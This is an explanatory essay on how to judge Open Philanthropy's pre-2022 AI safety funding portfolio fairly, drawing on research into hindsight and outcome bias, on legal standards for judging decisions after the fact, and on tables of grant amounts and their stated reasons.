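# Judging pre-2022 AI safety portfolios without hindsight bias

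## What pre-2022 AI safety portfolios are criticised for

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems far more capable than those in use when the field began. Some people in the field do technical research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, and others work on laws, standards and institutions. From 2015 to 2021 the field was small, and philanthropists paid for most of the work outside AI companies.

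Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the main funder. The foundation mostly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that it held "probably the majority of money in the field". It dominates the funding recorded from 2014 to 2019 in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history. The other funders were smaller. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) lists Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made small grants since 2017, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has spent mostly Jaan Tallinn's money since 2019. AI companies also funded their own safety teams.

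*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), by Open Philanthropy's leaders Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, describes the foundation's early grants as support for academic research, new policy research institutions, and training. Much of this was field-building, which means funding people and institutions so that a research field exists and grows, rather than paying for particular results. The foundation backed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in its first year and paid to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The full list of grants is more mixed than that label suggests. It includes general support in 2017 for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, as well as grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical theory of idealised agents, and, from 2021, to Redwood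 Research, which works with real models.

AI progress then sped up, and governments and the public began to pay attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Berger and Oehlsen write that by 2025, AI agents could do some computer tasks without supervision, and companies had put over $200 billion into AI data centres in a single year. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of June 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In February 2026, Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that models were about to manage tasks that take a person a full day, and models have kept improving since.

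### The criticism at its strongest

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "transformative AI" had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. The term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He added that the foundation would not be giving the cause such high priority if it did not hold this view.

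In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why he had picked twenty years. He wrote that a philanthropist should regard such a window as "urgent" because philanthropy often takes a very long time to pay off. He added that philanthropy is best at giving fields and institutions steady support while they grow, which he called "necessarily slow".

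A critic can make the case almost entirely from those two posts. The first funders' money matters most if transformative AI comes early, because a later arrival would give governments, companies and other donors time to start paying for safety work. Yet someone who starts a doctorate in 2017 finishes around 2022 and may lead a research group in the 2030s, and a new policy institute can need years to gain influence with ministers. On this reading, the foundation used the chance of AI in the 2030s to justify how much it spent, but ignored that chance when choosing what to fund, and so made grants better suited to AI arriving in the 2050s.

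The portfolios are also criticised for their content. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field about what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, and one of the most common answers was that it relied too much on overly theoretical arguments. This is weak evidence against funders, because the question was about the whole movement and the respondents reached no consensus.

Karnofsky's posts also offer some defence. He had once believed that technical work done in 2016 would be useless by the time transformative AI arrived, because the methods would have changed. He wrote that he dropped this belief for two reasons, one of which was that the argument carried much less weight if AI came within the twenty-year window. So the short window did shape at least some of the plans. He also preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, and he saw few projects that were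 ready for funding immediately. Judging whether the grants needed decades to pay off requires examining the grants themselves, because the label "field-building" does not show how long they needed.

### Three claims in one

People who make this criticism usually fail to distinguish three claims: that the forecast was wrong, that it was unreasonable at the time, and that the funding did not match it. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

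Whether the forecast was wrong depends partly on which forecast one means. The 2016 statement gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which is still a decade away, and almost no outcome could refute a minimum that low. Critics more often mean a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report, nicknamed Bio Anchors, estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities such as the computing done by a human brain. It gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a median date around 2050. Alexander now writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Transformative AI had not arrived when he wrote, so he was comparing the report with newer forecasts, but those draw on much more data.

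To show that the forecast was unreasonable when it was made, a critic needs evidence that was available then. Alexander's post contains some evidence that meets this standard and some that doesn't. He traces most of Cotra's error to one input, the speed at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. The speed measured later was far above Cotra's figure, but nobody had those measurements in 2020, so they can't show that her reasoning was bad at the time. However, Cotra also stated in the report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Readers could see that when the report came out, so it is valid evidence that the forecast was unreasonable.

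However, Open Philanthropy called its own view of AI's chances "very contentious" in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, which suggests that it expected readers to find the view too bold rather than too timid. Berger and Oehlsen likewise recalled in 2025 that the 10% figure had felt very bold in 2016. They knew by then how things had gone, so their recollection deserves less weight than a statement from the period.

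A separate criticism is that funders did not spend in line with their own forecasts. This could be true however accurate the forecasts were, since even a funder with perfect foresight could have failed to act on it. Judging the criticism requires looking at the grants, their dates, the reasons given for them and the alternatives available. Karnofsky has since said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. His account is relevant evidence, and it can be checked against the grants.

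The criticism that Open Philanthropy's grants ignored its AI forecast is in tension with the criticism that they followed a bad one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes the second in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), charging that the foundation's "invalidly arrived-at beliefs were in control of funding". Anyone who makes both criticisms has to say which part of the forecast the grants followed and which part they ignored. The obvious way to combine them is the specific, checkable claim that the grants followed the median date, some thirty years off, and neglected the 10% chance of something much sooner.

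### Judging from before and from after

Anyone judging pre-2022 AI safety portfolios risks two errors. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. For example, a football fan who bet on a home win might say after a heavy defeat that anyone could have seen it coming. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by the reasons available when it was made. A guest who drives home drunk, arrives safely and concludes that driving was fine has made this mistake.

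The remedy for both is to judge decisions *ex ante*, from before the outcome was known, rather than *ex post*, from after. Fire insurance is sensible ex ante for most households, even though ex post, in a year without a fire, the premium was wasted. An ex ante judgement relies on the *information set*, which is everything a decision-maker knew, or could have learned with reasonable effort, on the date of the decision. For the buyer of a used car, it includes rust that a mechanic would have found for a small fee, but not a safety recall that the manufacturer announces a year later. The information set includes what the decision-maker could have learned because otherwise a funder could excuse any mistake by not having looked.

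A *portfolio* is all of a funder's grants in one area, judged together rather than one by one. A good portfolio prepares for several possible futures, so some of its grants will probably turn out to be unneeded. A grant that only makes sense if AI comes in 2060 doesn't prove that the funder chose badly, provided that other grants cover the possibility that it comes in 2030.

With these terms the trouble with arguing from results fits into a small table.

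| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning** | Earned success: the funder weighed the plausible dates for AI, and the work was ready in time | Bad luck: the funder weighed the plausible dates, and AI came on one that had rightly seemed unlikely |
| **Bad reasoning** | Good luck: the funder gave no thought to dates, and the work happened to be ready | Earned failure: the funder gave no thought to dates, and the work came too late |

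An observer in 2026 can see, at best, how a portfolio turned out, but the criticism is about whether it was a good decision at the time. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, judges a forecast by its outcome alone when it says "The proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct". The post also makes a better argument. One of Cotra's yardsticks was all the computing that animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, and over 90% of that took place in nematode worms. The post argues that a method that counts worms had lost touch with its subject. Alexander answers that removing the extreme yardsticks barely changes the result. Whoever is right, they could have had this disagreement in 2020, so it is relevant to whether the decision was good at the time.

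Praise can also rely on hindsight. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Berger writes that the foundation's 2016 view of AI and its investments in field-building "seem very prescient in hindsight". This judges the portfolio by what happened later, as the critics do. The two sides also disagree about what the outcome shows, since the fast progress that made the portfolio look foolish to some made it look far-sighted to the people who ran it. Berger's criticism of 2024 is better argued. He says that spending on technical safety research was too slow that year, partly because the foundation failed to update fast enough on how AI progress was changing the returns to such work. This criticises the foundation's reasoning, so it would hold even if the slow spending had done no harm.

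A portfolio's outcome is some evidence of how well it was reasoned, but it is far from conclusive. Suppose that half of 100 portfolios are well reasoned, and that good reasoning leads to a good outcome 60% of the time and bad reasoning 40% of the time. Then 20 of the well-reasoned portfolios fail, and so do 30 of the badly reasoned ones. Someone who knows only that a portfolio failed should lower the probability that it was well reasoned from 50% to 40% (20 of 50).

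When a long shot fails, the failure is only weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was bad. Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving", which means backing risky projects in the expectation that many will fail and a few successes will make up for the failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that well-reasoned portfolios of this kind succeed 15% of the time and badly reasoned ones 10%. Out of 100 of each, 85 well-reasoned and 90 badly reasoned portfolios fail, so a failed portfolio still has a 49% chance of having been well reasoned. Success is stronger evidence, because 15 of the 25 successful portfolios, or 60%, were well reasoned. Success will be more informative than failure wherever even good bets usually fail.

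Having dozens of grants in a portfolio doesn't make it much easier to judge the funder. If the grants were independent bets, their combined record would soon show whether the funder had been careful. But many AI safety grants depend on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives early, the slow projects all fail together, and thirty such failures reflect one surprise about timing rather than thirty separate mistakes.

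### The steps of a fair judgement

To find the row, a judge has to go back to the reasoning and write down what people knew in, say, 2019 before asking whether the recent advances were foreseeable. A judge who asks that question first will fill the gaps with what everybody knows now.

1. Learn how knowledge of the outcome distorts judgement, and take precautions against it.
2. Establish what the funder paid for, when, and what reasons it gave at the time.
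3. Reconstruct the information set of that date, including what the funder could have found out cheaply and did not.
4. Test whether the advances of 2022 to 2025 were foreseeable. *Foreseeable* means that they deserved substantial probability on that information set, whether or not anyone predicted them.
5. Check the allocation against the funder's own probabilities. A funder can fail here even if its forecast was excellent.
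6. Separate bad luck from bad reasoning, using what the earlier steps turned up.
7. Decide which lessons apply to other portfolios and which belong only to AI in those years.
8. Give a verdict on each of the three claims separately.

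## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement, and what reduces the distortion

Baruch Fischhoff published the first experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students at Israeli universities read about 150 words on an event they probably did not know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. For this war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four endings were false.

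The students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory averaged 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, even though that ending was false. Fischhoff repeated the exercise with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Measured in odds, the rise was largest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. This matters for judging AI funders because AI went on to advance much faster than most forecasters expected.

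The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read no ending rated it 4.3. Someone reviewing AI papers from 2019 has the same difficulty, because the ones that pointed towards ChatGPT stand out today but were among thousands of others at the time.

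Fischhoff then asked 80 new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still overrated its likelihood by 9.2 points, which was not significantly better than the 10.8 points among students not given this instruction. In a third experiment, students guessed what other students who did not know the ending had answered, and their error was 8.7 points. This task is close to what a critic does when judging what a funder could have foreseen.

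Learning from an outcome is often reasonable. Fischhoff accepts that someone might learn from a Gurkha victory how much the mountain climate hurt the British army, and so reasonably give a similar victory a higher probability in the next war of that kind. The mistake is to assume that people knew this before the outcome. Critics who make the same mistake about AI, believing that the speed of progress was obvious, will conclude that funders needed to pay more attention, and may themselves miss the lesson that funders need plans that still work when something unexpected happens.

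### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists usually divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own forecast as closer to what happened than it was. Inevitability is the sense that events had to turn out as they did, and foreseeability is the sense that one could have predicted them. A person can believe that an outcome, such as an earthquake, was inevitable but that nobody could have predicted it.

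In 1972, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Memories of confidence are distorted in the same way. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, about 400 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards how well they had done. Training them to judge their own abilities better made no significant difference to this shift.

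The three components of hindsight bias do not always shift in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, psychologists measured all three in the same people. Memories shifted towards the outcome, as usual, but people rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after it happened than before. Some psychologists think that people who are disappointed by an outcome play down how foreseeable it was in order to feel better. A funder whose plans failed has a motive to play down how foreseeable the failure was, while a critic has a motive to exaggerate it.

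In AI safety funding, memory distortion mainly affects later accounts of what people thought and did. Karnofsky's later account of the time he spent on short timelines between 2016 and 2022 may be accurate, but a memo from those years would be better evidence. Likewise, what critics wrote at the time would be better evidence than their recollection of having seen it all coming. The other two components of hindsight bias also affect people who made no forecast, including someone evaluating the portfolios who first heard of AI safety in 2023.

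### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean *d* of 0.39, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. An earlier review of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), found an overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, which they called small. They also found that "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, can produce unusually large effects, so laboratory results based on trivia may exaggerate the problem.

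Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated the experiment where people try to ignore the ending, finding a *d* of 0.60 with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, they got a *d* of only 0.12. Pinto (2024), whose study also looked at depressive symptoms, reported the other failure. The two failed replications describe their null results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent.

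How widely the bias applies is also in doubt. Many scientists believe that researchers who don't write down their predictions in advance will later find their results unsurprising. Hartmut Blank and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 351 people presenting posters at conferences. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that they found almost no relationship between registering a study's predictions in advance and later describing its results as expected. They concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

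The bias is probably real, since two large reviews found it, but it is modest on average and varies a lot between settings. A defender of the funders therefore can't dismiss a critic just by mentioning the bias. Most critics know how AI developed, but some may still be right that its progress was foreseeable. The experiments do justify asking every critic for evidence from the time.

### Rating a decision by its result

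Outcome bias can occur even when the judge knows exactly how likely each result was. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Twenty students rated his doctor's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

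Each student rated both versions, spaced apart in a list of 15 cases. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, and 46% of the paired ratings were identical. Students still rated the decisions with good outcomes 0.70 points higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. So did the ratings of all four students who denied having taken outcomes into account.

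Students judging medical cases might suspect that the doctor knew more than the description included, so Baron and Hershey also tested bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the option he didn't choose also affected their ratings. They rated taking the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won. This second effect can make a funder's decision to turn down a project look worse when the project later does well.

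Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, just as a real decision has only one outcome. The bias was much larger than the average for hindsight bias, with a *d* of 1.10 when the doctor chose the operation and 0.77 when the patient did. The study tested a single scenario, so the bias may be weaker elsewhere. Its participants also held different beliefs from Baron and Hershey's students. Only 44 of them said that outcomes should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated successes higher. Most people therefore seem to judge by results partly because they think results should count, and not only by mistake. Readers who think so will not find an ex ante verdict on AI funders convincing until someone has argued for judging decisions by what was known at the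 time.

Baron and Hershey's argument includes an exception for cases where the decision-maker had information that the judge lacks. In those cases, the outcome is fair evidence about the decision. If a space shuttle explodes and nobody outside the agency has seen the engineering reports, outsiders can reasonably suspect a bad decision and open an inquiry. Once the judge has the reports, the explosion adds nothing to the case against the decision. The same limit applies to the earlier calculation, in which failure made a portfolio less likely to have been well reasoned. That inference is for people who can't see the reasoning, and it weakens with every internal memo or grant write-up they read.

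### A precaution judged before and after a flood

Critics of pre-2022 portfolios mostly accuse funders of failing to take a precaution, which resembles a negligence claim. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects such claims. They played half-hour recordings with slides to 76 Stanford students. Some watched a hearing to decide whether the city of Duluth should employ a bridge operator in winter to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. Others watched a trial with nearly identical testimony, held after the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

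An operator cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under a standard test of negligence, a precaution is required if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability, so the city had to hire the operator only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. The trial group's instructions were to use the probability as it stood when the city decided.

At the hearing, 24% of students (6 of 25), who did not know about the flood, chose to hire the operator. At the trial, where participants knew about the flood, 57% (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one.

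The gap alone does not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the trial group would be correcting an error. Here the testimony favours the students at the hearing. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never reached the height of the new bridge. A flood of the kind described also needed something to block the river. But where records are thinner, as they were for AI in 2016, the people deciding beforehand could easily be the ones in error. Showing that hindsight biases critics would therefore not show that the funders' own probabilities were sensible.

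The experiment has other weaknesses. A hearing and a trial have different purposes, and people at a trial may be looking for someone to blame. The students also worked alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Among students who reached the same verdict, the two groups gave similar probabilities, so some students may have picked a verdict first and then a probability to fit it. Anyone who reads a funder's record with a conclusion already in mind risks doing the same.

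### Which remedies work

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy and has the worst record. For half of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial group, the judge added that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked jurors to think of all the ways things might have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, against 58% of those who got no warning. Their review of earlier work found that urging people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers had also failed. Thirty years later, in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warnings have "no discernible effect". So a critic who opens with "I know this is easy to say now" has done little to reduce their own bias.

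Working out how the opposite could have happened helps more, provided that people actually do it. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the earlier studies where this method succeeded, participants had to state reasons for other outcomes or list facts that supported them. Jurors in their own study only had to imagine alternatives, and it made no difference. They suggested a verdict form on which jurors must write the alternatives out. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, the psychologists Hirt and Markman found that considering any other outcome helped about as much as considering the opposite, though there is little evidence that the method improves doctors' reasoning.

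It is less clear why this helps. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible mechanisms. People may settle on an answer between the two outcomes, or the exercise may make them less certain and so move their answers towards the middle. Neither requires them to work out what the evidence supported at the time. If fast AI progress deserved a high probability in 2019, a judge who drifts towards the middle would be too lenient. The written alternatives therefore need to be backed by facts from the period. "Progress might have stalled" is too vague to test, but a judge can check whether researchers in 2019 had published reasons to expect that making models larger would stop improving them.

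Hiding the outcome is the only method that could remove the bias completely. Courts could do this by splitting a trial, so that a jury decides whether the defendant was careless before hearing about the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies in which splitting trials reduced jury findings of liability. However, they doubt a court could keep jurors from guessing that an accident had happened, since there would be no lawsuit without one.

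Nobody can hide the development of AI from a judge in 2026. Written alternatives remain available, and parts of the third remedy can be saved:

- Few people know how a particular grant from 2018 turned out, even if they know how AI did. An assessor can take the original write-up, remove the recipient's name and everything written later, and give it to a reviewer from another field. This hides the result of the grant but not the speed of AI progress.
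- Forecasts, reviews and complaints from before 2022 come from people who could not have known what happened next. They are the closest thing to Fischhoff's group that read no ending, and they are more trustworthy than anybody's attempt to forget. They may still be wrong, as the hearing group might have been.
- A judge can write two verdicts on the same portfolio, one for the world as it is and one for a world in which AI stalled in 2020. If the rating of the funder's reasoning changes, the outcome has crept in.

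The bypass experiments give the third method some indirect support, since the bias was smaller when each student rated both outcomes than when each person saw only one. Aiyer and colleagues caution, however, that the two designs are hard to compare. None of these adaptations has been tested in a controlled experiment on AI funding. Using records from the time is the best of them, because evaluators don't have to try to ignore anything.

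### How the law handles the same problem

American law deals with hindsight bias more by limiting what judges may decide than by correcting their psychology. One such limit is the *business judgment rule*, which applies when shareholders sue a company's directors over a bad decision. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The court will not second-guess the decision unless the shareholders overcome that presumption, for example by proving that a director had a conflict of interest or that the board was grossly negligent in informing itself.

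In *Joy v. North*, a federal appeal decided in 1982, Judge Ralph Winter explained why courts should be reluctant to second-guess directors' business decisions. A decision that was reasoned when directors made it, he wrote, can look like a wild hunch years later to people who know what followed. He also argued that shareholders benefit when companies take risks, because larger profits usually come with larger risks, so courts should not give directors a reason to be too cautious. Kamin and Rachlinski have a similar worry about accident law, that people who expect to be judged harshly in hindsight will overspend on precautions. A foundation whose staff expect blame for every failed grant will likewise avoid the long shots it set out to fund.

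A 2009 Delaware case resembles the dispute over AI funders. Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors over huge losses on subprime mortgages, citing public warnings about the housing market that the board had supposedly ignored. The court dismissed those claims, holding that signs of a worsening market did not prove bad faith and that directors are not liable for failing to predict the future. The shareholders had picked out the warnings after the crash, when it was easy to see which ones mattered.

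The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most US states have adopted, requires courts to judge trustees who invest money for others by the "facts and circumstances existing at the time" and expressly rules out hindsight. Courts must also assess each investment as part of the whole portfolio and its strategy. A risky share that would be reckless as a trust's only holding can be prudent as 3% of a varied portfolio, and its collapse does not by itself make the trustee liable.

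The portfolio rule can also count against trustees. The Act normally requires them to diversify. A trustee who buys shares in thirty sound banks has not diversified, even though each purchase might be defensible on its own, because one banking crisis could ruin them all. In AI safety funding, a set of grants that all depend on AI arriving late would be similarly concentrated.

### Do these rules protect careless decisions?

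Rules of this kind protect directors only if they inquired properly before deciding. That is the usual reply to the objection that careless directors could escape liability by blaming almost any loss on bad luck. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, liable because they had not informed themselves before approving its sale. They approved it at a meeting of about two hours, relying on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, and had seen no study of what the company was worth. The court held them liable even though the sale looked good by results, with a price well above what the shares had been trading for.

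The trustee's duty is more demanding. The Prudent Investor Act requires trustees to use reasonable care and to make a reasonable effort to verify the facts relevant to an investment. A trustee who never checked a claim therefore can't plead ignorance when the claim turns out to be false. Trustees with special expertise must also use it.

The reply only partly works for company directors. The gross negligence standard is easy to meet, and boards learned to meet it by hiring advisers and keeping thorough minutes, which they can do without inquiring seriously. In 1986, partly in reaction to *Van Gorkom*, Delaware also began letting companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. Lawmakers accepted that some careless directors would escape liability because they thought scaring competent people away from boards would be worse.

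Someone assessing a foundation's past grants doesn't face that trade-off, because no one will have to pay damages. They can adopt the law's limits on evidence without its leniency. The trustee's standard of reasonable care, which is also the standard built into the information set, is a better model than the director's.

The test from the flood experiment can help decide how much inquiry was reasonable. Suppose a funder could have bought a $50,000 forecasting study before committing $10 million. If the study had a 5% chance of leading to a different allocation worth $2 million more, it was worth $100,000 on average, and skipping it was careless however AI then developed. If the chance was only 1%, the study was worth $20,000 and skipping it was sensible.

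Knowing the outcome can still distort that percentage. A judge who knows that algorithms improved faster than expected will think it obvious that the funder should have commissioned a study of algorithms. But in 2019 the same $50,000 could have funded studies of chips, regulation or public opinion, so the judge needs evidence from that time that algorithms deserved to come first.

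## Establish what was funded and why

The pages Open Philanthropy published about each grant are the best source on what it funded and why. The longer pages give the sum, the number of years it covers, the case for the grant and the foundation's doubts about it. Later estimates of spending in the field give the sums without the reasons, so they are useful mainly for checking how much a list of grants leaves out.

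Recipients' staff usually reviewed the grant pages before publication, which may have removed the bluntest criticism. Some of the amounts have also been revised. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, lists $1.3 million for five doctoral students on its page *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, while Open Philanthropy's page lists about $1 million for four. Open Philanthropy also updated the amount of a 2021 grant in April 2024. A copy of the page from the time of the decision, if one exists, is therefore a better source for reconstructing it.

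### Yearly totals

Estimates of yearly spending use different definitions, so they do not form a single series. The table shows two of these estimates alongside the amounts Open Philanthropy awarded to six main recipients, with each grant counted in the year it was awarded.

| Year | Estimated total for AI safety | Open Philanthropy's awards to six recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | none |
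| 2015 | $3.3m | none |
| 2016 | $6.6m | $6.1m |
| 2017 | $10.5m (forecast) | $36.2m |
| 2018 | no estimate | $1.2m |
| 2019 | about $40m | $60.0m |
| 2020 | no estimate | $10.0m |
| 2021 | no estimate | $59.9m |

The estimates up to 2017 come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all of this work. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows.

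The 2017 figure is a forecast from February of that year. It leaves out some money already on its way, including the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute. It also relies on a guess that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year. AI Impacts warned that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work, so some of the growth may just reflect higher pay.

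The 2019 estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours gives career advice and is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It estimated that the movement's donors gave $416 million to all causes in 2019, about 10% of it to AI. It called its figures "extremely rough" and partly guessed what donors other than Open Philanthropy had given. It did not count companies' spending on their own safety teams, which AI Impacts did.

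Single-year totals are misleading because Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money at once, so 80,000 Hours averaged the foundation's grants from 2017 to 2019. That average depended heavily on two grants, $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and $30 million to OpenAI. Their full amounts, averaged over the three years, come to about $28 million a year. Without them, the estimate for 2019 would be around $12 million, not far above the forecast for 2017.

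The awards to the six recipients are even more uneven, rising from $1.2 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2019. Spreading each grant evenly over the years it covered gives about $13 million for 2018 and $26 million for 2019. Four of the six recipients were still spending earlier grants in 2018, so a critic who looked only at awards might wrongly conclude that the foundation had lost interest in AI that year.

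Grants are best counted by award date when judging a funding decision, because the funder had only the information available at that time. Spending is a better measure of how much work was under way, and it can lag well behind awards. AI Impacts assumed that researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016 and 31% in 2017.

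*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* analyses the foundation's AI grants as a whole, using 107 entries from its database. Adjusted for inflation, the yearly total rose by an average of $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021. But a straight line explained only 42% of the variation between years, and with seven yearly totals the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The totals varied too much to infer much about the foundation's plans from a single year.

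The database's AI category also leaves out grants that partly supported AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $4.8 million to 80,000 Hours and $2.8 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and recorded neither under AI. Both organisations helped bring people into AI safety and other causes. Including a share of such grants would raise the AI total and make field-building a larger part of it.

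### The main grants

The six recipients received about $173 million in 15 grants between 2016 and 2021. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Mila is a machine learning institute in Montreal.

| Recipient | Awards | Total | Purpose | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019: $55m over five years; January 2021: $8m; August 2021: $38.9m over three years | $101.9m | Launch and run a think tank on security and new technology | Policymakers will need good advice on AI |
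| OpenAI | 2017: $30m over three years | $30.0m | General support, with a board seat for Open Philanthropy | A partnership to improve the outcome of transformative AI |
| CHAI | August 2016: $5.6m over five years; 2021: $12.0m over five years | $17.5m | Launch and expand an academic centre | Draw researchers into AI safety and establish it within machine learning |
| MIRI | 2016: $0.5m; October 2017: $3.75m over three years; 2019: $2.7m over two years; 2020: $7.7m | $14.6m | General support | Some chance that unusual research proves extremely valuable |
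| PhD fellowships | May 2018: $1.2m; 2019: $2.3m; 2020: $2.3m; 2021: $1.0m | $6.9m | Support for doctoral students in machine learning | Get able researchers working on AI's long-term effects early |
| Mila | July 2017: $2.4m over four years | $2.4m | Safety research by three professors and their students | Reach talented students who pass through a leading laboratory |

The list omits the Future of Humanity Institute, Redwood Research and many smaller recipients, so percentages based on it apply only to these 15 grants.

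CSET received more than the other five recipients combined. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency. Open Philanthropy predicted in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that if AI kept progressing quickly "in the coming years", demands for government action would become more frequent. It wanted officials to have advisers who understood accidents and arms races as well as the value of staying ahead. Its main doubt was that the grant might be premature, because the risks of advanced AI were still too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice. It also feared that CSET might prompt regulation too early. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and made a larger renewal grant that August.

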